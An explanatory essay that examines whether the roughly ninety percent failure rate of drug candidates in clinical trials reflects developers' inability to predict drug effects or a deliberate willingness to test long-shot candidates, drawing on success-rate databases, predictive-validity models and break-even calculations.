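# Do drug trial failure rates measure ignorance or willingness to take risks?

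## What the ninety percent figure counts

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to test it in people, normally in three phases of clinical trials, and win approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About nine in ten of the candidates that enter the first phase are never approved. Some people take this number as proof that experts cannot predict what a drug will do in the human body. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), for instance, connects six decades of high failure rates with the weakness of animal tests as a guide to human biology. Others reply that companies know most candidates will fail and test them anyway, because one success pays for many failures. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) suggests that a falling success rate may be a welcome sign that companies are taking on harder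 diseases. The dispute matters outside medicine because some people use the same number to argue that if specialists cannot foresee what a molecule does in a body, developers will not foresee what a powerful AI system does in the world.

The *attrition rate* is the share of drug candidates entering Phase I trials that never win approval. The *likelihood of approval* is the share that do, so an attrition rate of 90% is a likelihood of approval of 10%. The *ignorance reading* is the view that high attrition shows developers cannot predict what drugs do in people. The *risk-appetite reading* is the view that high attrition shows developers choose to test candidates they know will probably fail. The case for either reading depends partly on how researchers calculated the 90% figure.

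### The route to approval

A developer first tests a candidate drug in cells and then in several species of animal, looking for toxic effects and some sign that it works. Regulators have traditionally required this preclinical evidence before allowing a first trial in people.

Phase I mainly tests a drug's safety and pharmacokinetics, meaning how the body absorbs, distributes and clears it, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II is usually the first deliberate test of whether the drug helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug discovery, explains that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the biological hypothesis that acting on a certain target in the body, such as a particular protein, will help treat the disease. A molecule can behave as intended and still fail in Phase II because the hypothesis was wrong. Phase III tests benefit and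 harm again in larger trials, which are usually the longest and most expensive of the programme. The company then submits its results to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug.

Regulators can halt a dangerous trial and they rule on approval at the end, but the sponsor, the company paying for the work, decides whether to continue from one phase to the next. *What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?*, a study of recently approved pills, describes how large companies make these "go/no-go" decisions. They estimate each project's chance of technical, clinical and commercial success, rank the projects, and slow or stop the ones that compare badly. They also try to identify failures early to avoid paying for Phase III. A company can therefore drop a candidate without anyone having shown that it does not work.

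### The multiplication

The usual way to calculate the likelihood of approval is to find the share of programmes that pass each stage and multiply the shares together. Chancellor did this with data for 2014 to 2023 from Biomedtracker, a commercial database of drug development owned by his employer, Citeline. The data covered 10,954 programmes. The pass rates were 47.3% for Phase I, 28.0% for Phase II, 55.0% for Phase III and 91.8% for regulatory review:

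0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

Of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I, 473 go on to Phase II, 132 to Phase III, 73 to the regulator and 67 to the market. That is a likelihood of approval of 6.7%, or an attrition rate of 93.3%.

In these data, Phase I removes the most programmes, 527 of the original thousand, because far more programmes reach it than reach later phases. Phase II removes 341 but has the lowest pass rate. It stops 72 of every 100 programmes that reach it, and Chancellor calls it the greatest hurdle. Phase III removes about 60 and the regulator turns away six, so more than 99% of the failures happen before the company has asked for approval.

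Phase II used to stop more programmes than Phase I. BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016), a report from the biotechnology industry's trade association, used the same database for an earlier decade and found a Phase I pass rate of 63.2%. At that rate, of every thousand programmes entering Phase I, 368 stop there and 438 stop in Phase II. The drop in the Phase I pass rate accounts for most of the fall in the overall likelihood of approval since then. With the old Phase I rate and the newer rates for every later step, that likelihood would be 8.9%.

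Chancellor's explanation is that companies now enrol more patients in Phase I and look for early signs of efficacy there, so they can drop weak candidates sooner. This is surely partly right. But if companies were only catching in Phase I the drugs that would have failed in Phase II, the Phase II pass rate should have risen and the overall likelihood of approval should have stayed the same. Instead, the pass rates for Phases II and III fell too. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a shorter version of the analysis from Citeline's parent company, acknowledges that early efficacy testing does not fully explain the drop.

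### Why the published figures differ

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates of the likelihood of approval that range from below 7% to above 25%. The table gives the four successive Biomedtracker results, one variant of them, and the paper's own figure.

| Data | What counts as one candidate | Method | Likelihood of approval |
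|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedtracker, 2003–2011 | a drug in one disease | multiplying phases | 10.4% |
| Biomedtracker, 2006–2015 | a drug in one disease | multiplying phases | 9.6% |
| Biomedtracker, 2011–2020 | a drug in one disease | multiplying phases | 7.9% |
| Biomedtracker, 2014–2023 | a drug in one disease | multiplying phases | 6.7% |
| Biomedtracker, 2006–2015 | a drug, in its most advanced disease only | multiplying phases | 16.8% |
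| 18 large companies, 2006–2022 | a drug | approvals divided by drugs tested | 14.3% |

The largest gap in the table comes from how programmes are counted. Biomedtracker's analysts treat each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, so the antibody Rituxan in lymphoma is one programme and Rituxan in multiple sclerosis is another. A company that tries a drug in five diseases and wins approval in one is counted as having one success and four failures, even though it has a drug on the market. When BIO followed only the most advanced disease for each drug, the likelihood of approval rose from 9.6% to 16.8%. BIO prefers the lower figure because it better reflects where companies spend their money, which is reasonable for an investor. The higher figure is a better estimate of how often a new molecule turns out to be of any use, but it is still imperfect because when a drug fails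 in its leading disease, the database treats the next disease as the lead.

Multiplying the rates for each phase can also produce an overall rate that no actual group of drugs ever had. The Phase I and Phase III rates for 2014 to 2023 come from the drugs that left each phase in those years, and many of the drugs leaving Phase III had started long before. Demographers calculate life expectancy in much the same way, by combining this year's death rates at every age. The method avoids a twenty-year wait, but it works poorly for trials that merge two phases or skip one, which Schuhmacher and colleagues point out have become more common.

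For their own estimate, the researchers counted 2,092 active ingredients in trials registered by 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, and compared these with 274 first approvals by the FDA. The likelihood of approval ranged from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. The average of the 18 company rates was 14.3%, but in that average Novo Nordisk, with 29 ingredients, counts as much as Pfizer, with 234. Dividing all the approvals by all the ingredients gives 13.1%.

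Schuhmacher and colleagues contrast their 14.3% with the customary 10% and suggest that small biotechnology firms, which dominate the older samples, may have fewer capabilities or a greater appetite for risk. That may be true, but 14.3% is a rate per drug, while 10% is a rate per drug and disease. BIO's 16.8% is the fairer comparison, and against it the large companies do not look especially successful. Large companies also benefit from buying drugs that have already done well in trials, and the calculation cannot remove this advantage. Between 2015 and 2021, they obtained about 65% of their newly approved drugs from outside, mostly from biotechnology firms. When a company buys a drug after a good Phase II result, the drugs that failed alongside it are still counted in other companies' records.

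The count also includes programmes that were still running when it ended. Clinical development took ten years from end to end in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). A drug that entered Phase I in 2020 had little chance of approval by 2022, yet a count of inputs and outputs includes it among the drugs without approval, which lowers the measured success rate. Drugs already in late trials in 2006 had survived the earlier phases before the count began, which raises the rate. Schuhmacher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not correct for trials overlapping either end of their period, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

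Phase multiplication avoids this problem by leaving out any programme that has neither advanced nor stopped. But it depends on companies announcing their failures, and BIO suspects that some larger companies never publicly report Phase I failures. If so, the true Phase I pass rate is lower than the recorded one.

None of this makes the ninety percent figure wrong. Filipova and colleagues, who pooled published studies using several of these methods, put attrition between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s. But the choice of method makes small changes in the rate hard to interpret. The four Biomedtracker results come from overlapping periods, and BIO itself regarded 9.6% as statistically indistinguishable from the earlier 10.4%. Other trackers also do not always agree on whether success rates are rising or falling. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a large health-data company, reported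 that success rates rose in 2023, the last year of the period in which Citeline found its record low. The two findings are compatible, because one good year would barely change a ten-year average, but a reader who saw only one of them would be misled. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) found better Phase III results in 2024.

In the most recent update, from May 2026, Roland (2026) wrote in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry were unchanged from the year before, but he gave no overall percentage. His one new success rate, 75% in Phase I, is for a small set of programmes at small companies that used AI to find or design their drugs.

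### Differences between diseases

Approval rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the disease area. In Chancellor's data, the likelihood of approval for a programme entering Phase I is 19.1% in haematology (diseases of the blood), 17.0% in dermatology, 8.8% in psychiatry, 5.3% in neurology, 4.7% in oncology and 4.5% in respiratory disease. A blood-disease programme is therefore about four times as likely to reach the market as a cancer programme.

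These rates change over time within the same disease area. In BIO's data for 2006 to 2015, respiratory programmes had a 12.8% likelihood of approval, nearly three times the later figure. Between the two periods, the likelihood for infectious disease fell from 19.1% to 8.4%, while psychiatry's rose from 6.2%. Some of this change may be noise, since the rates for the smaller disease areas are based on a few hundred decisions each.

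Because success rates differ so much between diseases, the average can fall without any disease becoming harder to treat. In BIO's data, oncology made up 31% of recorded decisions and had a 5.1% likelihood of approval, compared with 11.9% for everything else. Weighting the two gives roughly 9.8%, close to the published 9.6%. If oncology had made up half of the decisions and nothing else had changed, the average would have been 8.5%. Chancellor thinks the growing share of cancer programmes has pulled the average down, but that cannot fully explain the fall, because the rate in haematology also fell, from 26.1% to 19.1%. The mix may now be shifting away from cancer. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that Citeline counted 9,036 cancer programmes in 2026, down from 9,476 in 2025, while the pipelines for cardiovascular disease and for blood and clotting disorders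 grew. If that continues, the industry's average could rise even if companies get no better at picking drugs.

The likelihood of approval also varies with the novelty of the drug. BIO's 9.6% includes both new molecular entities (compounds no regulator has approved before), which had a 6.2% likelihood of approval, and a group made up largely of reformulations and combinations of drugs already on the market, which had a 22.6% likelihood.

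### The candidates nobody tested in people

Every figure so far starts at Phase I. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020), in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, note that most of the literature on development times and success rates concentrates on the clinical stage. Success in people can only be measured for compounds tested in people, and developers normally drop a compound that poisons dogs or does nothing for mice. Some of the dropped compounds might have been safe and useful in humans, but nobody knows how many.

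This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use attrition to judge how well preclinical tests predict human results. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidates at the animal-testing stage, of which 20 would work in people. Its tests select 100 for human trials, including ten of the 20 good drugs. Attrition in the clinic is 90%, but the tests have raised the chance of success fivefold, from 2% to 10%, while rejecting ten good drugs. Suppose a second company has 1,000 candidates, of which 100 would work, and it ignores its animal data and picks 100 at random. About ten of them will work, so attrition is again about 90%, even though the selection was worthless and about ninety good drugs were rejected. The two companies' clinical records would look the same. Telling them apart would require giving the rejected compounds to people, which no regulator would allow.

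## The case that the rate measures ignorance

Supporters of the ignorance reading suspect that real companies resemble the one that picked its drugs at random more than they would like to admit. A candidate enters human trials, which are slow and expensive, only after passing every test its developers thought worth running. Filipova and colleagues cite estimates that each successful drug takes more than 13 years and costs up to $6 billion, with roughly three quarters of research spending going on candidates that fail. A company that could identify even half of its failures in advance would save a great deal of money. Companies have looked for ways to do this for decades and most of their candidates still fail, which suggests that they cannot tell which ones will.

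Companies do seem to mind failing. In *Vertex's executive chairman*, Leiden (2026) puts his company's trial success rate above 70%, compared with 10% to 20% for the industry, and credits fewer and smarter bets. That is the company's own figure, and a trial success rate may not be the same as a likelihood of approval. Still, an executive would be unlikely to boast about it if the industry didn't mind failure. But the claim also counts against the ignorance reading, because if one company can succeed that often by choosing better, its rivals' failures are partly a matter of choice.

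Many people who work on drugs would say they had no such choice. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes about the industry, put the clinical failure rate at 85% to 95% and attributed it to "mysterious flaws" in almost all of the industry's best ideas "that no one could have seen coming". Dementia Researcher's *When drug discovery fails scientists share their frustrations with the process* describes neurologist Jeffrey Rothstein's work on BIIB078, a drug for an inherited form of the nerve disease ALS. The drug was safe in mice, did not harm human brain cells, and did what he had designed it to do. In a Phase I trial, patients on the drug had higher blood levels of a protein associated with nerve damage than patients on placebo, and their muscle strength and breathing did not improve. Rothstein called the result the opposite of all the preclinical research. When colleagues asked how the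 drug could have failed, he told them he didn't know.

### Cars and airliners

Lowe returned to the subject in July 2026, after Filipova and colleagues published their paper. According to the Infinite Regress post *You can have a "fail fast" mentality*, he asks audiences to imagine a car industry in which 91% of new designs could not leave the factory, and then an aircraft industry in which 91% of new airliners could not get off the ground. Most people would say that such manufacturers did not know how to build cars or aircraft, and nobody would praise them for a healthy appetite for risk.

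Engineers also have plenty of bad designs, but they discard them in the simulator, where outsiders never see them. This is one reply to Lowe, but it supports Lowe's argument, because aircraft designers have models good enough to expose most fatal flaws before anyone builds the aircraft. Drug developers lack models that good, so they discover many fatal flaws in patients. That lack is the ignorance that supporters of this reading think the failure rate measures.

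A new car also reuses most of an older car's design, while a new drug may be the first of its kind. A fairer comparison might be with BIO's group of mostly reformulated and combined drugs, which succeeded much more often than new molecules. But more than three quarters of those programmes still failed, and a car company whose updated models failed that often would be in serious trouble.

The aircraft analogy is weaker on money. A manufacturer would never build an airliner that had a one in ten chance of flying, because no airliner earns enough to pay for nine that crash. A successful drug might earn enough to pay for nine failures, so a failure rate that would be unacceptable for an aircraft maker could be sensible for a drug company. In a related objection to Lowe, Infinite Regress argues that a company cannot aim both to fail fast and to fail rarely.

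### Six decades of failure

Lowe's 91% comes from Filipova and colleagues, who have made the most thorough attempt so far to track attrition over time. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for English-language studies with original figures, and kept 32 publications from 2,147 records. Twenty-five of these gave a total of 60 attrition rates for periods between 1963 and 2017. Seventeen gave reasons for failure, which the researchers divided into 36 datasets, by clinical phase where possible.

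| Decade | Attrition figures | Mean attrition | Datasets on reasons | Mean share of failures with biological reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 14 | 89.7% | 5 | 80.6% |
| 1970s | 14 | 80.8% | 9 | 70.6% |
| 1980s | 8 | 79.5% | 4 | 72.5% |
| 1990s | 5 | 88.1% | 2 | 73.5% |
| 2000s | 11 | 90.7% | 11 | 79.5% |
| 2010s | 8 | 90.8% | 5 | 84.0% |

Filipova and colleagues conclude "with high certainty" that attrition was about 91% in the 2010s, and they find no detectable improvement since the 1960s. The recent level is believable, since nearly all the figures for the 2000s and 2010s fall between 87% and 95%. The comparison with the 1960s is much less reliable. Studies of the earlier decades relied mostly on company surveys and often covered fewer than 100 drugs. One found 90.5% attrition among 211 compounds in trials from 1963 to 1965, and another found 98.2% among 333 compounds from American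 firms between 1963 and 1966. The corresponding success rates, 9.5% and 1.8%, differ about fivefold even though the studies cover almost the same years.

The decade means also give every figure equal weight, although the smallest sample had 58 compounds and the largest had 21,143. Many studies cover overlapping years and some draw on the same databases, so the same drug may appear several times. The researchers could not check for duplicates because the studies do not name their drugs. The researchers also chose not to do a formal meta-analysis, which would have weighted the studies and estimated the uncertainty in the result.

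If the dip in the middle of the table is real, the simplest version of the ignorance reading cannot easily explain it. Success rates roughly doubled between the 1960s and the 1980s, then fell by half. If attrition measured ignorance directly, developers in the 1980s must have understood their drugs better than developers did thirty years later, after the human genome had been sequenced.

Filipova and colleagues also examine why drugs fail. They count a reason as biological if it concerns something developers usually assess in animals first, such as safety, efficacy, or how the body absorbs and clears the drug. All other reasons, including commercial and strategic decisions, count as non-biological. On average, biological reasons account for 76.9% of failures and non-biological reasons for 23.5%. The total exceeds 100%, probably because some drugs failed for more than one reason. Biological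 reasons make up the majority in all 36 datasets and at least 70% in 27 of them.

This 77% is an average of datasets, many of which cover a single phase of trials. A dataset of eight failures counts as much as one of 503, so the average is not quite the share of all failed drugs that failed for biological reasons. The researchers also put undisclosed reasons and reasons listed as "other" in the non-biological group. This makes their estimate of the biological share more conservative, since some of the undisclosed failures were presumably biological.

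Several of the researchers have a stake in the answer. The lead author belongs to Doctors Against Animal Experiments, and five others work for companies that offer non-animal testing methods or services. They registered their protocol in advance, and two reviewers extracted the data independently. Their attrition rates agree with those from commercial databases, so possible bias is more of a concern in their interpretation than in their counts. Filipova and colleagues reason that if most failures are biological, and developers test the same properties in animals first, then the animal tests do not predict well enough.

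*Industry survey challenges the 90% failure rate of animal tests*, from EARA, an association that defends animal research, points out that the failure rate does not identify which test failed to predict the outcome, so the rate alone cannot show that animal tests in particular are to blame. It cites a survey of 45 drug companies in which 98% used laboratory cell models and 58% used non-animal methods to assess whether candidates worked. A drug that fails in patients has therefore usually passed several kinds of test. This does not count against the ignorance reading, which requires only that the tests together predict poorly.

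There is some evidence that better tests would have caught particular failures. Filipova and colleagues describe a study of Liver-Chips, small devices that hold living human liver cells. The chips flagged 13 of 15 drugs that had damaged patients' livers after passing animal tests, and they flagged no harmless substances. The sample is small, and one of Filipova's co-authors works for Emulate, which makes organ chips. If the result holds up, drug developers could have foreseen failures that animal tests missed.

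### Why more searching did not help

Drug developers' tools have improved greatly since the 1960s. According to Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds in a year, and screening them against a protein later became ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of drug selection to find out why better tools had produced so little.

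In the model, every candidate has two scores. One is its result *Y* in a test, such as an experiment in mice. The other is *R*, how well it would do in people if a company developed it fully and took it to the regulator. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, written ρ, is the test's *predictive validity*. If ρ is 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as human trials would. If ρ is 0, the ranking is worthless. The company takes forward every candidate whose test score reaches a cutoff *y*, and a drug counts as good if its human score reaches a standard *r*. The share of selected drugs that turn out to be good is then:

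P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*)

A company can raise this share by screening more candidates and accepting only those with the best scores, or by using a test with a higher ρ. Scannell and Bosley varied both and found that, over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 raised the share more than screening ten times as many candidates. They suspect that most drug researchers would consider a 0.1 difference in ρ small or unmeasurable, while everyone would notice a tenfold increase in screening.

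Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, the test has a ρ of 0.4, and the company takes the best candidate in every thousand. By their formula, about 14% of its selections will be good. If it screens ten times as many and takes the best in every ten thousand, this rises to about 21%. If it still takes the best in every thousand but uses a test with a ρ of 0.5, about 23% will be good.

Screening ten times as many candidates raises the cutoff from 3.09 to 3.72 standard deviations above the average, a gain of 0.63. But a candidate's expected human score is only ρ times its test score, so if ρ is 0.4, the expected human score at the cutoff rises by just 0.25. Keeping the cutoff at 3.09 and raising ρ by 0.1 would increase it by 0.31. If ρ is zero, test scores don't predict human scores, and 1% of the selected drugs will be good however many the company screens.

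Drug development has several stages, so the effects of good or bad tests compound. At each stage, the ratio of good to bad candidates is multiplied by the share of good ones that pass divided by the share of bad ones that pass. Scannell and Bosley simulated a case in which a tenth of the starting candidates are good and a tenth would clear the cutoff on any one test. With a single test at a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, a company must screen 14 candidates for each good drug it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it must screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it must screen 70. With four tests, it must screen 22 if every correlation is 0.9 and about 739 if every correlation is 0.3. Of the drugs that pass all four tests, 91% are good in the first case and 48% in the second.

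An extra test can even make predictions worse if its results agree closely with those of an earlier test but poorly with those in humans. Researchers therefore cannot validate a new cell model just by showing that it matches results in mice.

Scannell and Bosley use the model to suggest how success rates could fall while knowledge grew. A test that predicts human results well leads to good treatments. Once a disease has good treatments, companies have less reason to work on it, so they move on to diseases with worse tests. On this account, success depends less on what developers know about biology in general than on whether their tests predict human results in the diseases they are still trying to treat. This would explain why attrition was lower in the 1980s than it is now, and it is the best way to reconcile that fact with the view that failure rates measure ignorance.

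This explanation is still a hypothesis. The model shows what would follow from a fall in predictive validity, but not that one occurred. Developers never directly measure most of the correlations in the model. In a later article, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues argue that the industry gives too little attention to predictive validity partly because it is so hard to measure before projects succeed or fail. The model also allows other explanations of high attrition. If good drugs become rarer, or if better treatments raise the standard a new drug has to meet, more of the selected drugs will fail even if the tests are just as good as before.

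According to Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell still thinks people overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a drug's chances, because clinical success rates stayed flat for fifty years despite these tools. Filipova and colleagues' figures suggest that success rates instead fell by about half over that time, which would strengthen his point.

### Biological failures and unforeseen failures

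Low predictive validity explains why so many drugs fail, but it doesn't show that the failures surprised anyone. People who read the rate as a measure of ignorance often treat a failure with a biological cause as one that nobody foresaw. Sueur (2026) does this explicitly in *The 5% Problem*, a review of the debate over animal testing. He accepts that a drug can miss approval because the money ran out or the trial was badly designed, and that such cases are no evidence against animal tests. But when a drug proves ineffective or unexpectedly toxic in people, he counts that as a failure of prediction, because an animal study had indicated otherwise.

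However, a good result in animals may only convince a sponsor that a drug's chance of working in people has risen from 1% to 10%. Suppose the sponsor tests 100 drugs, believing each has a 10% chance, and 90 fail because they do not help patients. Filipova and colleagues would rightly record 90 biological failures, but the sponsor expected that many.

The same is true of the example with a ρ of 0.4. The test was quite useful, since it raised the share of good drugs from 1% to 14%. But 86 of every 100 selected drugs would still fail for biological reasons, and anyone who knew the test's record would have expected about that many.

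Some of Sueur's evidence makes it harder to believe that failures are a surprise. He reports that more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects, which suggests that many promising results in animals are exaggerated. He also found ten works defending animal experiments, and none defended current practice unconditionally. If even the defenders know that results in animals often don't hold up in people, the executives who approve trials presumably know it too, and can lower their estimates accordingly.

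Defenders of the ignorance reading can answer that a 10% estimate itself reflects ignorance. If a sponsor knew which ten of a hundred drugs would work, it would test only those and save the cost of testing the other ninety. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank future successes above future failures. A weather forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Similarly, drug developers may have a fair idea of how many of their drugs will fail without knowing much about which ones. That would be a serious kind of ignorance, but it is different from misjudging the overall failure rate.

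Even Rothstein's drug is a less clear case than it first appears, because the failure that surprised him may not have surprised the sponsor. The drug, BIIB078, failed in a direction that none of his experiments had suggested. But in Chancellor's data a neurology programme entering Phase I has a 5.3% likelihood of approval, and an executive who started from that figure would have expected the drug to fail, though perhaps not in that way. To tell how much the sponsor foresaw, one would need the probability it wrote down before the trial. The 36 datasets behind the 77% contain only the reasons for failure, and Filipova and colleagues say they did not examine how companies manage their portfolios or whether they set out to "fail fast".

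## The case that the rate measures willingness to take risks

People who defend high failure rates usually accept that most candidates fail because they don't help patients, but deny that testing them was a mistake. A company may have no idea which of its candidates will work, but it knows roughly what the trials cost and what a successful drug earns, and from those two figures it can work out the lowest chance of success that makes a candidate worth testing.

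### The break-even rule

Suppose a company thinks a candidate has a probability *p* of winning approval. An approved drug would be worth *V*, and the company expects to spend *C* on finding out. *V* is the present value of all the drug's future profits, so money that arrives in fifteen years counts for less than money now. *C* covers future spending only, because the company cannot recover what it has already spent. On average, the company gains by going ahead if:

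*p* × *V* > *C*

The *threshold* is the lowest estimated chance of success at which a developer goes ahead. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the threshold is *C* divided by *V*. A *marginal candidate* is one that only just meets the threshold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a drug candidate has an expected remaining cost of $60 million and would be worth $1.2 billion if approved. Its break-even chance of approval is 60/1,200, or 5%. A company that tested 100 such candidates, each with exactly a 5% chance, would spend $6 billion and could expect five approvals worth $6 billion in total. It would break even on average with an attrition rate of 95%. If each candidate had the 6.7% chance that Chancellor found for the industry, the same spending would bring in about $8 billion.

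A company can accept a lower chance of success if the approved drug would be worth more or the trial would cost less. The company could accept a 2.5% chance if the drug were worth $2.4 billion, or if the expected cost fell to $30 million. In pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*, Chancellor uses both points to explain the industry's record-low success rate. He suggests that more efficient trials can make it worthwhile to test unproven drug targets, and he names obesity, Alzheimer's disease and the liver disease MASH as areas where success has been rare but potential sales are now enormous. He takes the falling success rate as a sign that the industry is more willing to take risks.

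### The option to stop

The $60 million in the example is much less than a full set of trials would cost, because the company will probably not have to pay for all of them. Suppose Phase I costs $15 million, Phase II $40 million and Phase III $200 million, for a total of $255 million. If the company had to commit all of that at the start, its break-even chance would be 255/1,200, or about 21%. But it can stop after any phase. With Chancellor's pass rates, it has a 47.3% chance of reaching Phase II and a 13.2% chance of reaching Phase III, so its expected cost in millions of dollars is:

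15 + (0.473 × 40) + (0.132 × 200) ≈ 60

Being able to stop therefore lowers the threshold from 21% to 5%. The company can apply the rule again before each phase, counting only the remaining costs.

| Decision | Expected remaining cost | Break-even chance | Chance of approval at Chancellor's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start Phase I | $60 million | 5% | 6.7% |
| Start Phase II | $96 million | 8% | 14.1% |
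| Start Phase III | $200 million | 17% | 50.5% |

A company in this position can sensibly let doubtful candidates into Phase I and be much stricter about Phase III. Even in Phase III, it could reasonably test a drug with only a one in five chance of success.

The option to stop is only useful if the early trials are informative. A company that abandoned half its drugs at random after Phase I would save money on later trials, but it would also lose half its future successes. If a cheap early trial separates good drugs from bad ones more accurately, the company can afford to test drugs with lower odds of success, so its willingness to take risks depends partly on prediction.

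### What investors expect

Share prices give some idea of the real payoffs and costs. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2022) measured how much drug companies' market value changed when they announced a new candidate or an approval. Investors have usually priced in most of an approval before it happens, so the rise on approval reflects only part of the drug's value and has to be scaled up. If investors thought a drug had a 90% chance of approval and the company's value rose by $200 million when it was approved, that $200 million was the remaining 10% of the drug's value, so the drug was worth $2 billion.

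In the August 2026 version of the paper, an approved drug from a small company is worth $2.16 billion on average. A new candidate at the start of preclinical research is worth $50 million after subtracting its expected development cost. That cost is only $38 million because just 6.6% of small companies' candidates win approval and most never reach the expensive late trials. This estimate starts before Phase I, so the $38 million is not directly comparable with the invented $60 million.

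The paper estimates that the expected gross profit from a new candidate is $88 million, after allowing for the risk of failure and the long wait. This is more than twice the expected cost, so if costs stayed the same, the chance of approval could fall from 6.6% to a little under 3% before the average candidate stopped being worth developing. By this estimate, companies can make a healthy profit even when more than 90% of candidates fail.

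The figures are also fairly good evidence that investors have a realistic idea of the overall failure rate, though not that they can tell which candidates will fail. Investors consider a new candidate worth little more than 2% as much as an approved drug, which would make no sense if they expected most candidates to succeed.

Among individual diseases, cancer fits the risk-appetite reading. Aryal and colleagues estimate that an approved cancer drug from a small company is worth $6.6 billion, three times the average, and in Chancellor's data cancer drugs are among the least likely to be approved. Companies seem to accept worse odds when a successful drug would be worth more. But Aryal and colleagues' estimates become unreliable when they divide the drugs this finely. For example, they put the entire expected cost of developing a gastrointestinal drug at $3 million, although they estimate that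 preclinical work alone costs about $19 million for the average small-company drug. Their estimates for large companies are also shaky, because one announcement by a company with many products may change what investors think of its other drugs.

### Failing fast and failing rarely

Infinite Regress defends the 91% failure rate by arguing that a company can't aim both to fail fast and to fail rarely. In the opening lines of the July 2026 post, relayed by a link-sharing site, the blogger objects that Lowe and the paper he quotes both treat that rate as a bad thing.

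A hypothetical portfolio shows why the two aims conflict. A company has 20 strong candidates, each with a 20% chance of approval, and 80 weak ones, each with a 6% chance. For simplicity, every candidate has the same expected cost of $60 million and every approved drug is worth $1.2 billion. If the company tests only the strong candidates, it can expect four approvals, an attrition rate of 80% and a profit of $3.6 billion. If it tests all 100, it can expect 8.8 approvals, an attrition rate of 91% and a profit of about $4.6 billion. An executive could lower the failure rate by dropping the 80 weak candidates, but the company could then expect to earn about $1 billion less and bring patients about five fewer drugs.

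A commentator in Fortune (2019) says a company could avoid all Phase III failures for lack of efficacy by running only "easy" studies, but thinks nobody needs that. Chancellor likewise expects the companies that serve patients best to take calculated risks, "perhaps at the expense of overall clinical success rates".

The company has to calculate the risk carefully because a small difference in the odds can turn a profit into a loss. If the 80 weak candidates each had a 4% chance instead of 6%, the overall failure rate would be 93% instead of 91%, and the company would lose about $1 billion by testing them. An outsider who saw only the failure rates could hardly tell the good decision from the bad one.

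Infinite Regress's claim also holds only for a given state of knowledge. If drug developers had anything as good as an aircraft designer's simulator, they could test thousands of bad ideas quickly, reject them before Phase I, and have a low failure rate in the clinic.

London and Kimmelman (2015) give the most careful defence of high attrition in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*. They accept that researchers understand diseases and drugs very incompletely, and argue that this makes attrition a necessary part of developing drugs rationally. Researchers have to search an enormous range of compounds, doses, diseases and treatment schedules. Small, quick trials let them cover much of that range cheaply, but produce many false positives, especially where few candidates work.

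Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates work, and that a quick trial gives a promising result for 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The trial picks out 40 good drugs and 190 bad ones, so 83% of the promising results are false. It still raises the share of good drugs among the remaining candidates from 5% to 17%, and it may cost much less than testing all 1,000 rigorously. Researchers also follow up the largest early effects, which are the most likely to be partly due to luck, so effects tend to shrink in later trials.

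London and Kimmelman add an ethical reason to expect failure. Doctors should randomly assign seriously ill patients to a new or a standard treatment only if experts are uncertain which is better. If that uncertainty is well founded, new treatments should turn out worse about as often as better. Chancellor's 55% pass rate for Phase III is close to what we would expect on this principle, though passing Phase III does not always mean doing better than the standard treatment. A much higher pass rate might mean companies were giving some patients a treatment experts already believed was worse.

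They also argue that a well-run trial that fails can still teach researchers something about the disease, or about which patients and doses to avoid. This benefit depends on other people seeing the results. Kimmelman and his co-workers looked at drugs that reached Phase III but were never licensed, and found published results for only 37% of the trials. Companies have reasons not to publish, since rivals can use the findings and investors prefer a simpler story. Failed trials therefore teach researchers less at present than they could.

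### Thresholds that are too low or too high

Even a company that applies the break-even rule correctly may not choose the best threshold for society. Its *V* leaves out health benefits that it can't charge for and knowledge that helps other researchers. If the approved drug in the first example were worth $3 billion to society and $1.2 billion to the company, the best threshold for society would be 2%, but the company would reject candidates with a 3% or 4% chance of success. The opposite can happen with a drug much like one already on sale, which may earn its maker a lot of money by taking customers from a rival while doing little for patients.

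The people who make the decisions may also have different interests from the company's owners. Suppose a company has one drug, $60 million in the bank and trial results that have cut the drug's chance of approval to 2%. If continuing would take the whole $60 million for a chance worth $24 million, the investors would do better to take their cash back. But the staff would lose their jobs if the company stopped and closed, so they are better off continuing even with a 2% chance of approval.

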